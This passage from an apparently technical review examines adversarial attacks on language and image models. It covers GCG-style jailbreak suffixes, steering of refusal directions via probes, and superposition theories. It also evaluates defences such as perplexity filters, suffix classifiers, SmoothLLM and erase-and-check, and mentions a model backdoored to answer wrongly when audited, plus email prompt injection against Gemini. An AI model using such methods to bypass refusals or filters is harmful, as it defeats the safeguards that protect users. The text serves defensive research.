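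Those disguises were readable paraphrases that present the request as fiction or satire. Yeo and colleagues used them as suffixes because they found GCG, which produces gibberish, ineffective on both models. The paraphrases lowered the refusal features by 72% on Gemma and 35% on Llama, so ordinary words can evidently change the features that control refusal.

*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that different GCG suffixes activate overlapping sets of SAE features, with more overlap within a family of models than between families. The paper uses this overlap to explain why suffixes transfer between models. However, the shared features might just respond to the strange punctuation and broken words that most GCG suffixes contain.

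### When a changed feature changes behaviour

An attack has to do more than change the reading at one point, even when it uses a direction that controls behaviour. Winninger, Addad and Kapusta (2025) showed this in *Using Mechanistic Interpretability to Craft Adversarial Attacks against Large Language Models*, using probes that separate harmful from harmless requests in Llama 3.2 1B. They optimised three tokens to make the probes classify a harmful request as harmless, and varied the number of layers they targeted.

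Targeting only a layer about a third of the way through the model made the probe there classify the activations as harmless, but they quickly returned to the harmful side in later layers, and the model refused every time. Targeting a late layer as well made 54% of attempts succeed. Adding a third target between the two kept the activations on the harmless side from the first target onwards, and every attempt succeeded.

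An input can therefore fool a probe at one layer without changing the model's behaviour, as can also happen with the SAE readings that Li and colleagues changed. Later layers can still recover the information from other parts of the residual stream or from the tokens of the request. The reply will change only if the new reading lasts until the model starts generating it.

Targeting several layers worked well on other small models too. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that each method got a model to answer, as judged by another language model with manual checks of unclear cases.

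| Model | Probes | Refusal direction | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 91 | 95 | 85 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 88 | 53 | 6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 80 | 40 | 0 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 84 | 54 | 53 |

These rates are far higher than the few per cent of harmful replies that Cakar and colleagues obtained. Winninger and colleagues optimised new tokens for each request, which is easier than finding one suffix for all of them, and they used each layer's own refusal direction. The models and judges also differ, so it isn't clear which difference matters most.

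The same study compares steering through the input with steering through the activations. Successful suffixes kept the refusal reading negative through the whole network, including at layers the search hadn't targeted, while random tokens in the same positions did not. When the researchers edited the activations directly at four layers, the reading drifted back towards refusal between the edits. The edited activations also remained unlike ordinary ones, whereas the suffixes produced activations about as close to ordinary ones as random tokens did. The comparison includes only suffixes that worked, so it may exaggerate how stable their effect is.

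This helps answer a question that Mishra and colleagues left open, which is how close a prompt can come to a steered activation. Winninger and colleagues had to match the activation only along the refusal direction, at a few layers, and the tokens could produce any values along the other directions.

Graham and colleagues provide the clearest case outside refusal. They fine-tuned a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model to give wrong answers to science questions whenever a system log in the prompt contained signs that someone was auditing the model. They first searched for text that made wrong answers more likely, but never found anything resembling the trigger. They then trained a probe to detect the trigger and optimised the text towards the probe's direction. The resulting prompts made the model give wrong answers nearly 100% of the time.

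The probe was trained on examples of the trigger, so an attacker would already have had to know what the trigger looked like. The optimised prompts also resembled the trigger much more closely than the earlier ones did. The search may have worked by rediscovering meaningful text, as ADAPT did with magnets, rather than by finding noise with the same effect. Similarly, when Winninger and colleagues searched for words that raise the refusal reading, they found slurs and words such as "malware".

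The direction also has to represent what the attacker wants. Winninger and colleagues trained their probes mostly on requests about hacking, with few about weapons. Many of the suffixes they found for requests about bombs stopped the model from refusing, but it then wrote computer code defining an object called "Bomb".

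## Why optimised noise can reach a feature that random noise misses

Optimised noise changes a classifier's output far more often than random noise of the same size, partly because the search picks many small changes that push the output in the same direction. But this doesn't explain why changes that look nothing like a concept push a network towards it. One explanation is superposition, in which networks store features in overlapping directions, so activating some features partly activates others. A rival explanation is that the noise contains real patterns from the training data that people don't notice.

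### Five features in two dimensions

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained tiny networks to compress five features into two numbers and reconstruct them. When all the features were usually active, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent from 90% of inputs, the network stored all five, with their directions spaced like the corners of a pentagon. These directions overlap, which does less harm when the features are rarely active together.

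Suppose the five features, in order around the pentagon, are "cat", "lemon", "truck", "violin" and "snow". Neighbouring directions are 72° apart. The network reads a feature by taking the dot product of the activation vector with that feature's direction. An input containing only a lemon gives a reading of 1 for "lemon", but also a false reading of cos 72°, or 0.31, for "cat", which is called interference.

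The network can filter out the false reading from a single neighbouring feature by subtracting, say, 0.4 from every reading and setting negative results to zero. A real cat still gets a reading of 0.6 after the subtraction. But "lemon" and "snow" are both neighbours of "cat", so an input that activates both gives "cat" a reading of 2 × cos 72°, or 0.62, before the subtraction. This is high enough to pass the filter even though the input contains no cat. If lemons and snow rarely appear together in the training data, training puts little pressure on the network to prevent this error, but an attacker can search for inputs that cause it.

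### How small overlaps add up

Large models have far more dimensions, so each overlap can be much smaller. If $v_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, scaled to length 1, and $a_i$ is its activity, the reading for feature $j$ is

$$v_j \cdot h = a_j + \sum_{i \ne j} a_i \,(v_j \cdot v_i)$$

The first term is the feature's own activity and the sum is interference.

In a model with 4,096 dimensions whose features point in random directions, for example, two features typically have a dot product of about ±1/√4096, or ±1/64. One fully active feature therefore changes the reading for another by only about 0.016. If an attacker activates 64 features that all overlap positively with the target, the interference adds up to 64 × 1/64 = 1, the same reading as if the target were fully active. If the 64 features are chosen at random, the positive and negative overlaps mostly cancel, and the total is typically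 √64 × 1/64, or 0.125.

The attacker gains more from choosing the signs when the activation is spread over more features. Activating 4,096 features at 1/64 of full strength also gives a reading of 1 if every overlap has the right sign, but typically only 0.016 if the signs are random. The advantage is the square root of the number of features, so it has grown from a factor of 8 to a factor of 64. The gradient of the target's reading with respect to another feature's activity is the overlap between them, so a gradient search can find the right signs without the attacker knowing what any of the features represent.

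Real features don't point in random directions, and there may be no input that activates the required combination. The same arithmetic applies to pixels in a network without superposition, because any score that adds up many inputs responds more to coordinated changes than to random ones. Superposition helps explain why the changes needn't resemble the target.

### Changing the amount of superposition

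Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested whether superposition makes networks vulnerable to adversarial examples. They trained 30 toy networks to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them. The training data ranged from dense to sparse, because sparser data leads a network to store more features. They then attacked each network with changes one-tenth the size of the average input and measured the reconstruction error.

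Networks that stored more features per dimension were generally more vulnerable. When Gorton and Lewis calculated the attacks directly from the networks' weights, the correlation was about 0.99. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Elhage and colleagues' experiments, which used the same kind of attack, vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed. But Gorton and Lewis also found that vulnerability to gradient attacks dipped when features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions, so the arrangement of features matters as well as their number.

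Changing the sparsity also changes the test inputs, which makes the networks harder to compare. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should make the effect look smaller, because sparse inputs give an attack fewer active units to use.

The researchers also tested the reverse relationship by training toy networks on a mix of ordinary and attacked inputs. At a given sparsity, these networks stored fewer features per dimension than networks trained only on ordinary inputs. In one pair they examined closely, the ordinary network had about twice as much interference between features.

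The evidence from a real network is less direct, because Gorton and Lewis couldn't control its superposition. They trained SAEs on the activations of versions of the image classifier ResNet18 that had undergone adversarial training at different strengths. With the same number of active features, the SAEs reconstructed the activations of the more robust networks more accurately. Gorton and Lewis interpret this as a sign of less superposition and say they can't think of another cause. Shi and colleagues object that the study left possible confounds untested. For example, activations that vary along fewer directions might be easier to reconstruct whether or not features overlap.

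In the last stage of ResNet18, a multi-step gradient attack raised the average number of active SAE features from 126 to 351, while a weaker single-step attack raised it only to 128. We would expect this if strong attacks work by activating many interfering features. But an SAE might also use more features because the activations are unfamiliar, as with scrambled photographs.

### Predicting an attack from overlapping directions

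*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) uses a toy task in which each input contains evidence for several classes and the correct answer is the class with the most evidence. The network has fewer internal dimensions than classes, so the class directions overlap. Because the rule is known, the researchers could recompute the correct answer after an attack and count only real mistakes.

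Let $W_e$ be the matrix that maps the input to the internal dimensions, and let $w_s$ and $w_t$ be the directions that the network uses to read the source and target classes. For a change of limited size, the best attack is

$$\delta \propto W_e^{\top}(w_t - w_s)$$

In these networks, the evidence for each class $i$ points in roughly the same direction as $w_i$, the vector used to read it out. The attack therefore changes that evidence in proportion to $w_i \cdot (w_t - w_s)$.

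In the pentagon example, the formula for turning "cat" into "truck" gives −1.81 for "cat", 0 for "lemon", 1.81 for "truck", 1.12 for "violin" and −1.12 for "snow". The best attack removes evidence of a cat and adds evidence of a truck, but it also adds evidence of a violin and removes evidence of snow. If each class had its own dimension, the values for "violin" and "snow" would be zero.

Attacks found by gradient search had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with the formula's predictions, compared with zero for random directions. This close match is almost automatic in a linear network, because the gradient consists of the same vectors as the formula. The tests that varied how much the class directions overlapped are more informative. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, the class directions became orthogonal and none of 1,000 attacks caused a real mistake. With the number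 of dimensions fixed, adding classes steadily reduced accuracy under attack.

Stevinson and colleagues then tested vision transformers on four collections of small photographs. They added a narrow layer before the final classification and varied its width. For each successful attack, they measured how far the changed pixels pushed the network towards every class, and compared this with the pattern predicted from the class directions. They left the source and target classes out of the comparison because including them would have made the match look better than it was. In one attack that changed the network's classification from truck to car, the perturbation also suppressed "horse" and strengthened "ship". The table shows the average correlation between the measured and predicted patterns.

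| Photographs | 0.2 dimensions per class | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.16 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| STL-10 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.18 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.33 |

The prediction works best where the researchers forced the classes to overlap, but it can also work without a narrow layer. When stronger weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, reduced the number of dimensions a network effectively used from 29 to 6, the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

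However, Shi and colleagues note that the transformers' accuracy under attack stayed low and roughly flat as the width of the layer changed. Removing most of the overlap in the last layer didn't make the transformers safe. Overlap in earlier layers might explain this, or the attacks might exploit something else. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability but may not be necessary. Their main tests treat output classes as the features, which doesn't establish that interference lets an attacker activate a chosen concept in a middle layer.

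### Interference that models share

If attacks exploit overlaps, they should transfer between models that have similar overlaps. Stevinson and colleagues tested this by training toy networks from different random starts. When the inputs were uncorrelated, each network arranged its features differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When inputs came in correlated pairs, 33% transferred. When correlations linked all the classes in a ring, the networks learned nearly identical arrangements, and 98% transferred. Rotated versions of an arrangement count as the same here, since only the angles between features matter.

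*Signal in the Noise*, by Gong, Lai and colleagues, looks for shared interference in two small language models, Pythia-70M and GPT-2-Small. The researchers searched for pairs of SAE features whose descriptions were unrelated but whose directions overlapped. Steering along one feature made words associated with the other more likely, and the effect was larger for pairs that overlapped more.

They then collected text that activated features interfering with a target in both small models, and put snippets of it before prompts to larger models. The table shows the percentage of cases in which this brought words of the target type into the model's 30 most likely next tokens. "Related" means text that activates the target feature itself.

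| Target | Model | Related | High interference | Low interference | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | Llama-3.1-8B | 33.8 | 20.8 | 19.6 | 18.2 |
| Locations | Gemma-2-9B | 10.2 | 12.7 | 11.4 | 10.7 |
| Locations | Llama-3.1-70B | 37.2 | 28.2 | 23.1 | 24.5 |
| Numbers | Llama-3.1-8B | 56.0 | 31.9 | 32.9 | 30.6 |
| Numbers | Gemma-2-9B | 48.4 | 29.9 | 30.6 | 27.2 |
| Numbers | Llama-3.1-70B | 25.6 | 8.9 | 6.7 | 7.1 |
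| Science | Llama-3.1-8B | 49.7 | 20.1 | 19.0 | 17.9 |
| Science | Gemma-2-9B | 46.8 | 20.4 | 19.3 | 20.2 |
| Science | Llama-3.1-70B | 67.3 | 48.2 | 43.6 | 42.2 |

High-interference text beat random text in every row, but by at most six percentage points, and in two rows low-interference text did better. Several other types of target showed no clear transfer. The abstract describes reliable transfer "without access to model internals", but the stronger of the two methods tested on larger models requires that access, because it adds vectors to their activations. An outside attacker could use only the snippets, which give weak control over what a model writes.

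Some of the shared interference may reflect real associations. Two language models assessed 459,229 of the shared pairs, and 27.7% were classified as plausibly linked by at least one model. In a separate test, GPT-5-mini compared a high-interference pair with a low-interference pair whose descriptions were equally dissimilar, and picked the high-interference pair as more closely related 64.3% of the time. Associations in the training text could explain why separately trained models have similar overlaps.

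### Fragile patterns in the data

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that adversarial perturbations use patterns that really do help to classify images. In their paper, a feature is any function $f$ that assigns a number to an input, such as how furry an animal looks. With two classes labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if

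$$\mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,] > 0$$

so that it tends to have the same sign as the label. It is non-robust if an attacker's best allowed change $\delta$ can reverse this:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min_{\delta}\, y f(x+\delta)\big] < 0$$

Suppose a faint texture scores 0.1 on every dog and −0.1 on every cat. The sign of the score identifies the animal perfectly, but an attacker who can shift the score by 0.3 can reverse the sign. If the animal's shape scores 2 for dogs and −2 for cats, the same shift leaves the sign unchanged. Ordinary training rewards a network for using both features. Random noise would seldom contain the right texture, but optimising the noise would find it.

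Their main evidence comes from the relabelling experiment that Park and colleagues later adapted for universal perturbations. A new network learns from photographs with small perturbations made using an existing network. Each photograph's new label matches its perturbation but usually not what the photograph shows. The table gives the new network's accuracy on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs.

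| Training set | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Restricted ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| One fixed new label for each class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the strongest evidence. If every cat in the training set has a "dog" perturbation and the label "dog", a network that learns from the visible animal will call ordinary cats dogs. The new network still classified 43.7% of the CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten classes. The perturbations must have carried information that also exists in ordinary photographs.

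Ilyas and colleagues also processed photographs to keep mainly the features that an adversarially trained network used. A new network trained in the ordinary way on these images was fairly robust, so vulnerability depends on the data as well as the training method. Attacks also transferred most often to the types of network that learned most from the relabelled photographs. This is consistent with attacks transferring because different networks learn the same fragile patterns.

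Superposition alone doesn't predict the relabelling result. If a perturbation exploited overlaps specific to one network, another network should learn nothing useful from it. Gorton and Lewis reply that perturbations contain interfering combinations of useful features, but they don't test this. Their explanation works only if different networks have similar overlaps. Stevinson and colleagues found some evidence of this in vision transformers, where the overlaps between classes were similar across training runs.

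The fragile-pattern account has limits too. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that another researcher built adversarial examples from which a new network couldn't learn to classify ordinary images. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs" and treats them as blind spots of a particular set of weights. New networks also learned relatively little from the universal perturbations that dominate a photograph.

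Researchers also disagree about what the fragile patterns are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many are small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether the patterns are useful in general, because if they were, a network should be able to learn good representations from them alone.

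Both accounts can be true, since one is about patterns in the input and the other is about how a network stores them. Stevinson and colleagues suggest that the same feature could be robust in a network that stores it separately and fragile in one where it interferes with a decision.

### What adversarial training changes

Adversarial training searches for the most damaging allowed change to each training example, then adjusts the weights $\theta$ to reduce the resulting loss:

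$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta} \mathcal{L}(x+\delta, y; \theta)\Big]$$

Under both accounts, this should improve robustness but somewhat reduce accuracy on ordinary images. If vulnerability comes from superposition, the network must store fewer features or arrange them with less harmful overlap. A wider network should then lose less accuracy, because it has room to keep features apart. If vulnerability comes from fragile patterns, the network must stop relying on information that helps it classify ordinary images, and extra width wouldn't make that information safe to use. The predictions about width are inferences from the two accounts.

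*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) combines the accounts in a toy network with 100 features and 20 dimensions. Elimadi made 30 features strong, to represent robust patterns, and 70 weak, to represent fragile ones. Adversarial training reduced superposition by making the network drop exactly the 70 weak features at all four sparsity levels tested. A network with ordinary training kept all 100 features at two of those levels.

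The design made this outcome likely. The strong features were 30 times larger than the weak ones, and the size of the attack depended on the whole input. At the highest sparsity, the attack was about 0.9 by a rough calculation, while a weak feature could never exceed 0.2. An attack could therefore overwhelm any weak feature, and dropping one barely hurt the network's performance.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) give a different explanation in *Feature Purification*. They prove that even when the features in its data are orthogonal, a two-layer network can learn to classify almost perfectly and still be vulnerable to attack, so overlap between features isn't the cause. During ordinary training, each neuron picks up a small component that responds weakly to many features at once. Natural inputs contain only a few features, so they barely activate this component, but an attack can activate it strongly.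 Adversarial training mainly removes the component and leaves most of what the neuron has learned unchanged.

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, directly tested whether adversarial training reduces superposition. They calculated each SAE feature's share $p_i$ of the total activity and used it to estimate the effective number of features:

$$F = e^{-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i}$$

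Four equally active features give $F = 4$. If one feature has 97% of the activity and three have 1% each, $F$ is about 1.2. Dividing $F$ by the number of neurons gives the paper's measure of superposition.

Adversarial training increased the number of effective features on two-class tasks, at most doubling it, but reduced it by up to 60% on ten-class tasks. Single-layer networks with eight hidden units lost features, but those with 512 gained them, even with ten classes. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, early layers lost up to half their effective features, while the deepest layers ended up with as many as four times more than they started with. Bereska and colleagues conclude that whether networks add or drop features depends on whether they have spare capacity.

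These results contradict the simple prediction that greater robustness always means less superposition. They are harder to reconcile with Gorton and Lewis's ResNet18 results, but the two studies used different photographs and measures, and neither measured interference between features directly. A network could have more features in a less vulnerable arrangement, as the dip for opposite pairs suggests. Bereska and colleagues also report patterns they can't explain. For instance, on some three-class tasks, mild adversarial training increased the number of features, but stronger training reduced it below the starting level.

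Adversarial training can make a classifier much more robust. Allen-Zhu and Li compared ordinary and adversarially trained versions of the image classifier ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10. The ordinary version classified more than 80% of clean photographs correctly but none under attack. Adversarial training raised accuracy under attack to more than 42%, while accuracy on clean photographs was more than 65%. These figures are from 2020, so they show the trade-off between robustness and accuracy on clean photographs rather than the best current performance.

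Adversarial training also takes more computation, because the search has to run throughout training. With a ten-step search, each update to the weights needs about eleven passes forwards and backwards through the network instead of one. For language models, generating new suffixes for every update would take far more computation.

The protection can also fail against a stronger search. In *Claudini*, for example, automatically designed attacks still made a language model write a chosen word.

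## Filtering inputs that look like noise

Adversarial training takes a lot of compute, and a developer has to repeat it for every new model. Defences that reject suspicious inputs, or alter them before the model processes them, take less compute and leave the model unchanged. They stop most suffixes from an ordinary GCG search but do much worse against attacks that read like normal text. Even a low rate of false alarms can also make them impractical.

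### Perplexity filters

Optimised text usually looks like gibberish, partly because it contains rare tokens, and language models give gibberish a low probability. Perplexity turns this into a score. For a text of $n$ tokens,

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})\right)$$

where $p$ is the probability that a language model gives to each token after reading the ones before it.

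Suppose the four tokens of an ordinary phrase have probabilities of 0.5, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.2. Their product is 0.01, and the perplexity is 0.01 to the power of −1/4, or about 3.2. If four tokens of gibberish have probabilities of 0.01, 0.001, 0.0001 and 0.001, the product is 10⁻¹² and the perplexity is 1,000. On average, each gibberish token is as hard to predict as a random pick from 1,000 options.

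Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, used GPT-2, a small language model, to measure the perplexity of about 1,400 GCG prompts and 175,000 ordinary ones. Nearly 90% of the attacks had a perplexity above 1,000, which was also about the best threshold for a simple filter. But some ordinary prompts had perplexities ten times higher than the attacks. Many of these were very short, whereas a GCG prompt consists of a complete request plus a long suffix. Alon and Kamfonas therefore trained a classifier on both perplexity and length. It caught 355 of the 359 GCG attacks in the test set, but none of the 23 jailbreaks written by people.

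Averaging over a whole prompt can also hide a short attack in a long text. If 80 tokens have a perplexity of 10 and another 20 have a perplexity of 1,000, the whole prompt scores only about 25. A windowed filter avoids this by scoring a few tokens at a time and using the highest score.

*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild et al., 2023) tested both kinds of filter on five small chat models. The threshold was just high enough to let through every request in a standard set of harmful requests without suffixes. The windowed filter then caught every GCG attack, and the plain filter caught at least 99%. The plain filter wrongly flagged an average of 6% of ordinary instructions, and the windowed filter an average of 9%. The windowed filter's rate ranged from 2.5% to 16% across models.

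### Why false alarms dominate

Attacks are probably rare among the prompts that a popular chatbot receives. Suppose ten out of a million prompts are attacks, and a filter catches nine of them but wrongly flags 1% of the harmless prompts. It would raise about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than one in 1,000 flagged prompts would be an attack. For half of the flagged prompts to be attacks, the filter could wrongly flag only nine of the 999,990 harmless ones. The windowed filter would wrongly flag almost 90,000 of them at the average rate that Jain and colleagues measured.

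Each window adds another chance of a false alarm. If a filter wrongly flags one window in 1,000, and errors are independent across windows, it will flag about 5% of harmless prompts with 50 windows.

False alarms also affect some users more than others. Alon and Kamfonas found high scores for programming code, mathematical expressions, misspelt English, irregular symbols and text in other languages. Serial numbers and passwords should score high too, because they are hard to predict. A rare language may look like noise because the scoring model's training data contained little of it. Even one typo can trigger a false alarm. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) reports that adding a "d" to the end of "This film is good" raises its GPT-2 perplexity from 137 to 1,045, which is above Alon and Kamfonas's threshold.

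A developer can't fix this by copying a threshold that worked elsewhere. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) points out that perplexities from different language models aren't comparable.

False alarms matter less if the filter doesn't reject the prompts it flags. Jain and colleagues suggest sending flagged prompts to another defence, or using them to look for users who repeatedly attempt attacks.

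### Attacks that read fluently

A perplexity filter works only if attacks look improbable, but an attacker can optimise for readability too, as Graham and colleagues did with prompts that activate internal features. Jain and colleagues tested this against their own filters by adding a perplexity penalty to GCG. At a modest penalty, the suffixes almost always passed the plain filter, but only 20% passed the windowed one, and they worked about as rarely as requests with no suffix. Shortening the suffixes from 20 tokens to 10 raised the success rate from 32% to 52% and the share that passed the windowed filter from 17% to 32%.

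Jain and colleagues concluded that filters might hold up better for text than they had for images, because searching over tokens is much harder than searching over pixels. Since then, researchers have developed searches designed to produce fluent suffixes. In *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026) collected 1,012 attacks, 200 of them from GCG and the rest from four newer methods. They also chose 1,012 harmless prompts with a spread of perplexities similar to that of the attacks from three of the newer methods, which are designed to preserve fluency. They measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless prompt. Plain perplexity had an AUROC between 0.46 and 0.51 on six models, where 0.5 is chance.

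The plain filter's near-chance result shows that fluent attacks overlap with real harmless prompts so much that no threshold can separate them. The matching made such a result almost inevitable, so it doesn't measure how the filter would do on everyday traffic. Windowed filters did better, scoring 0.77 to 0.91 with the best window size for each model.

Alshaalan and Rodrigues also proposed a detector that looks for a lasting change partway through a prompt. At each token, it measures the entropy of the model's predictions, which is high when many next tokens are plausible. It subtracts the typical entropy of the developer's fixed instructions, rescales the difference to give $Z_t$, and keeps a running total that can't fall below zero:

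$$W_t = \max(0,\; W_{t-1} + Z_t)$$

If the differences alternate between −1 and 1, the total never exceeds 1, but four differences of 1 in a row raise it to 4. The detector raises an alarm when the total crosses a threshold, and it estimates where the suffix began from the last point at which the total was zero.

This detector scored 0.82 to 0.91 and matched or beat the best windowed filter on five of the six models. The improvement seems to come more from the running total than from entropy, because a running total of ordinary token improbability scored even higher on LLaMA-2-7B. The detector adds little computation for a developer, whose model already produces these probabilities. But the LLaMA-2-7B results suggest that, at the threshold with the best overall balance, it flagged roughly a fifth of the harmless prompts. Those prompts were chosen to be difficult, so the false alarm rate on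 everyday traffic could be lower. Alshaalan and Rodrigues acknowledge that an attacker might search for suffixes that keep the entropy steady.

They also tried the detector as a first stage before Llama Guard. In a stream of 17,297 prompts, 4.2% of them attacks, it reduced the number Llama Guard had to check by 34% to 42%, depending on the version, without noticeably reducing the combined system's accuracy. This may be a more realistic use for such a detector than rejecting prompts on its own.

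Readable attacks get past perplexity filters even when they weren't designed to. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) collected 100 jailbreaks that rely on devices such as role-play and hypothetical scenarios. A perplexity filter flagged none of them on any of six open models, at any of five thresholds.

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), from Google DeepMind, tests a different threat, in which an attacker sends an email containing hidden instructions and the model, while helping the recipient, reads it and leaks private information. On Gemini 1.5, perplexity filters caught 68% to 90% of the emails from an attack that produces gibberish, while flagging at most 1% of harmless ones. On Gemini 2.0, the same kind of attack succeeded 98% of the time despite the filter. This may be because the attack emails were easier to read, since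 the published example for Gemini 2.0 is mostly readable English with a little gibberish at the end. Two attacks that write readable instructions succeeded 65% and almost 100% of the time.

### Recognising and removing suffixes

A filter can also learn to recognise optimised suffixes instead of relying on one score. *Adversarial Suffix Filtering* (Khachaturov and Mullins, 2025) uses one small model to split a prompt into sentence-like segments and another to classify each as normal or adversarial. It deletes the adversarial segments and passes on the rest, so the chat model receives the request without the suffix and can refuse it.

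The classifier was trained on ordinary instructions and more than 400,000 suffixes from GCG and two versions of AmpleGCG, a language model that generates suffixes. For the test, AmpleGCG produced 20 suffixes for each harmful request, and an attack counted as successful if any of them worked. The table gives the success rates in per cent.

| Target and version of AmpleGCG | No filter | With filter |
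|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, original | 81.1 | 1.8 |
| Llama-2-7B, newer | 93.1 | 4.0 |
| GPT-3.5, original | 92.1 | 16.9 |
| GPT-4, newer | 18.4 | 3.9 |

According to the abstract, the filter reduces the success rate to below 4%, but this isn't true for GPT-3.5. In one of the failures, the filter removed the gibberish but left two ordinary words from the suffix, which were enough to make GPT-3.5 comply. Khachaturov and Mullins blame the model's weak safety training.

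The filter's drawbacks are modest. Its two models have 387 million parameters in total and need 1.7 GB of graphics memory. On five standard benchmarks, most scores changed by a few per cent or less, though one fell by 5.1%. The filter also cut the success rate of two tricks for evading perplexity filters from about 80% to 16–18% on GPT-3.5.

However, the test suffixes came from the same generators as the training suffixes. The classifier can recognise a familiar kind of noise, but the results don't show how it would handle suffixes optimised to pass as normal segments. Khachaturov and Mullins say that the filter might miss attacks without a distinct suffix, such as handwritten jailbreaks.

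### Random changes and a vote

Optimised suffixes are fragile, as Cherepanova and Zou found when they changed single tokens in gibberish prompts. *SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) uses this fragility as a defence. It makes several copies of a prompt, randomly changes a small percentage of the characters in each, and runs the model on each copy. An automatic judge decides which replies are jailbreaks, and the system returns a reply that matches the majority verdict.

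If each copy disarms the attack with probability $\alpha$, and the results are independent, the chance that at least half of $N$ copies do so is

$$\sum_{t=\lceil N/2 \rceil}^{N} \binom{N}{t} \alpha^t (1-\alpha)^{N-t}$$

With five copies, the vote stops the attack 94% of the time when $\alpha$ = 0.8, but only 32% of the time when $\alpha$ = 0.4, which is worse than using one copy. Voting therefore helps only if the random changes usually break the attack. Robey and colleagues use this formula to give a guarantee, assuming for simplicity that a suffix always fails once a certain number of its characters have changed.

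Without a defence, GCG succeeded on 98% of requests to Vicuna and 51% of requests to Llama 2. Using two copies of the prompt reduced these rates to 14% and 3%. With more than six copies and enough characters replaced, both rates fell below 1%.

The system needs $N$ times as much computation, and the changes also damage harmless prompts. On a set of common-sense questions, Llama 2's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 70.3% with 20 copies and 5% of the characters changed. To avoid this loss, Robey and colleagues suggest using the copies only for the vote, then answering the original prompt unless every copy produces a jailbreak. They report similar protection from this version. It's hard to see why, because once the changes had stopped a suffix from working in the copies, the model would answer the original prompt with the suffix intact.

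Changing a few characters rarely alters the meaning of a readable prompt, so readable jailbreaks should survive. Pratap and colleagues tested SmoothLLM on their 100 jailbreaks and found an average success rate of 15.2%, compared with 13.3% without a defence. On one model, Phi-4, success rose from 24% to 38%, and they conclude that the defence made the model less safe. But differences between runs may be almost as large as that increase. The perplexity filter flagged nothing, so it can't have changed any replies, yet Phi-4's success rate in that test was 11%, compared with 24% without a defence.

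### Deleting tokens with a guarantee

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal et al., 2023) introduces erase-and-check, a method that works because a suffix leaves the harmful request intact. The method deletes the last token of a prompt, then the last two, and so on up to a limit $d$. A safety classifier checks the original and every shortened version, and the system rejects the prompt if the classifier flags any of them.

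If an attacker has added a suffix of at most $d$ tokens, one of the shortened versions is the original request. If the classifier flags that request on its own, erase-and-check is certain to flag the attack. This guarantee holds however the attacker found the suffix, and it covers fluent suffixes as well as gibberish. Llama 2, used as the classifier, recognised 92% of a standard set of harmful requests without a suffix, so the guarantee covers that 92%. A smaller classifier, trained for the task, recognised all of them.

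The number of checks depends on where the attacker may add tokens. For a 40-token prompt and a limit of 20 added tokens, there are 20 shortened versions to check if the added tokens come at the end. If they form one block anywhere in the prompt, there are 610. If they can be scattered, there are more than 600 billion. Kumar and colleagues also describe faster versions without a guarantee, one of which caught over 90% of GCG attacks while checking 30% of the shortened prompts.

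Every check can also raise a false alarm. Deleting the end of "How do I kill a frozen program?" leaves "How do I kill a", which a classifier might flag. With a limit of 20 tokens, the Llama 2 version wrongly rejected 3% of safe prompts, which would be about 30,000 in the example of a million prompts.

The guarantee doesn't apply when the attacker rewrites the whole request, because deleting parts of the prompt then can't recover a plain version of it. The readable jailbreaks that Pratap and colleagues collected succeeded 13.2% of the time on average under erase-and-check, almost the same rate as without it, and deleting more of the prompt made no difference.

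### Cleaning images

The equivalent defences for images are meant to disrupt the exact pixel values found by a search while keeping what a person would see. Blurring replaces each pixel with an average of its neighbours. If a perturbation changes adjacent pixels by +8, −8, +8 and −8, averaging them in pairs removes it completely. But if it raises a wide band of pixels by 8, blurring changes the perturbation only at the edges of the band. Blurring should therefore work less well against broad textures, such as some of the procedural noise that Co and colleagues tested.

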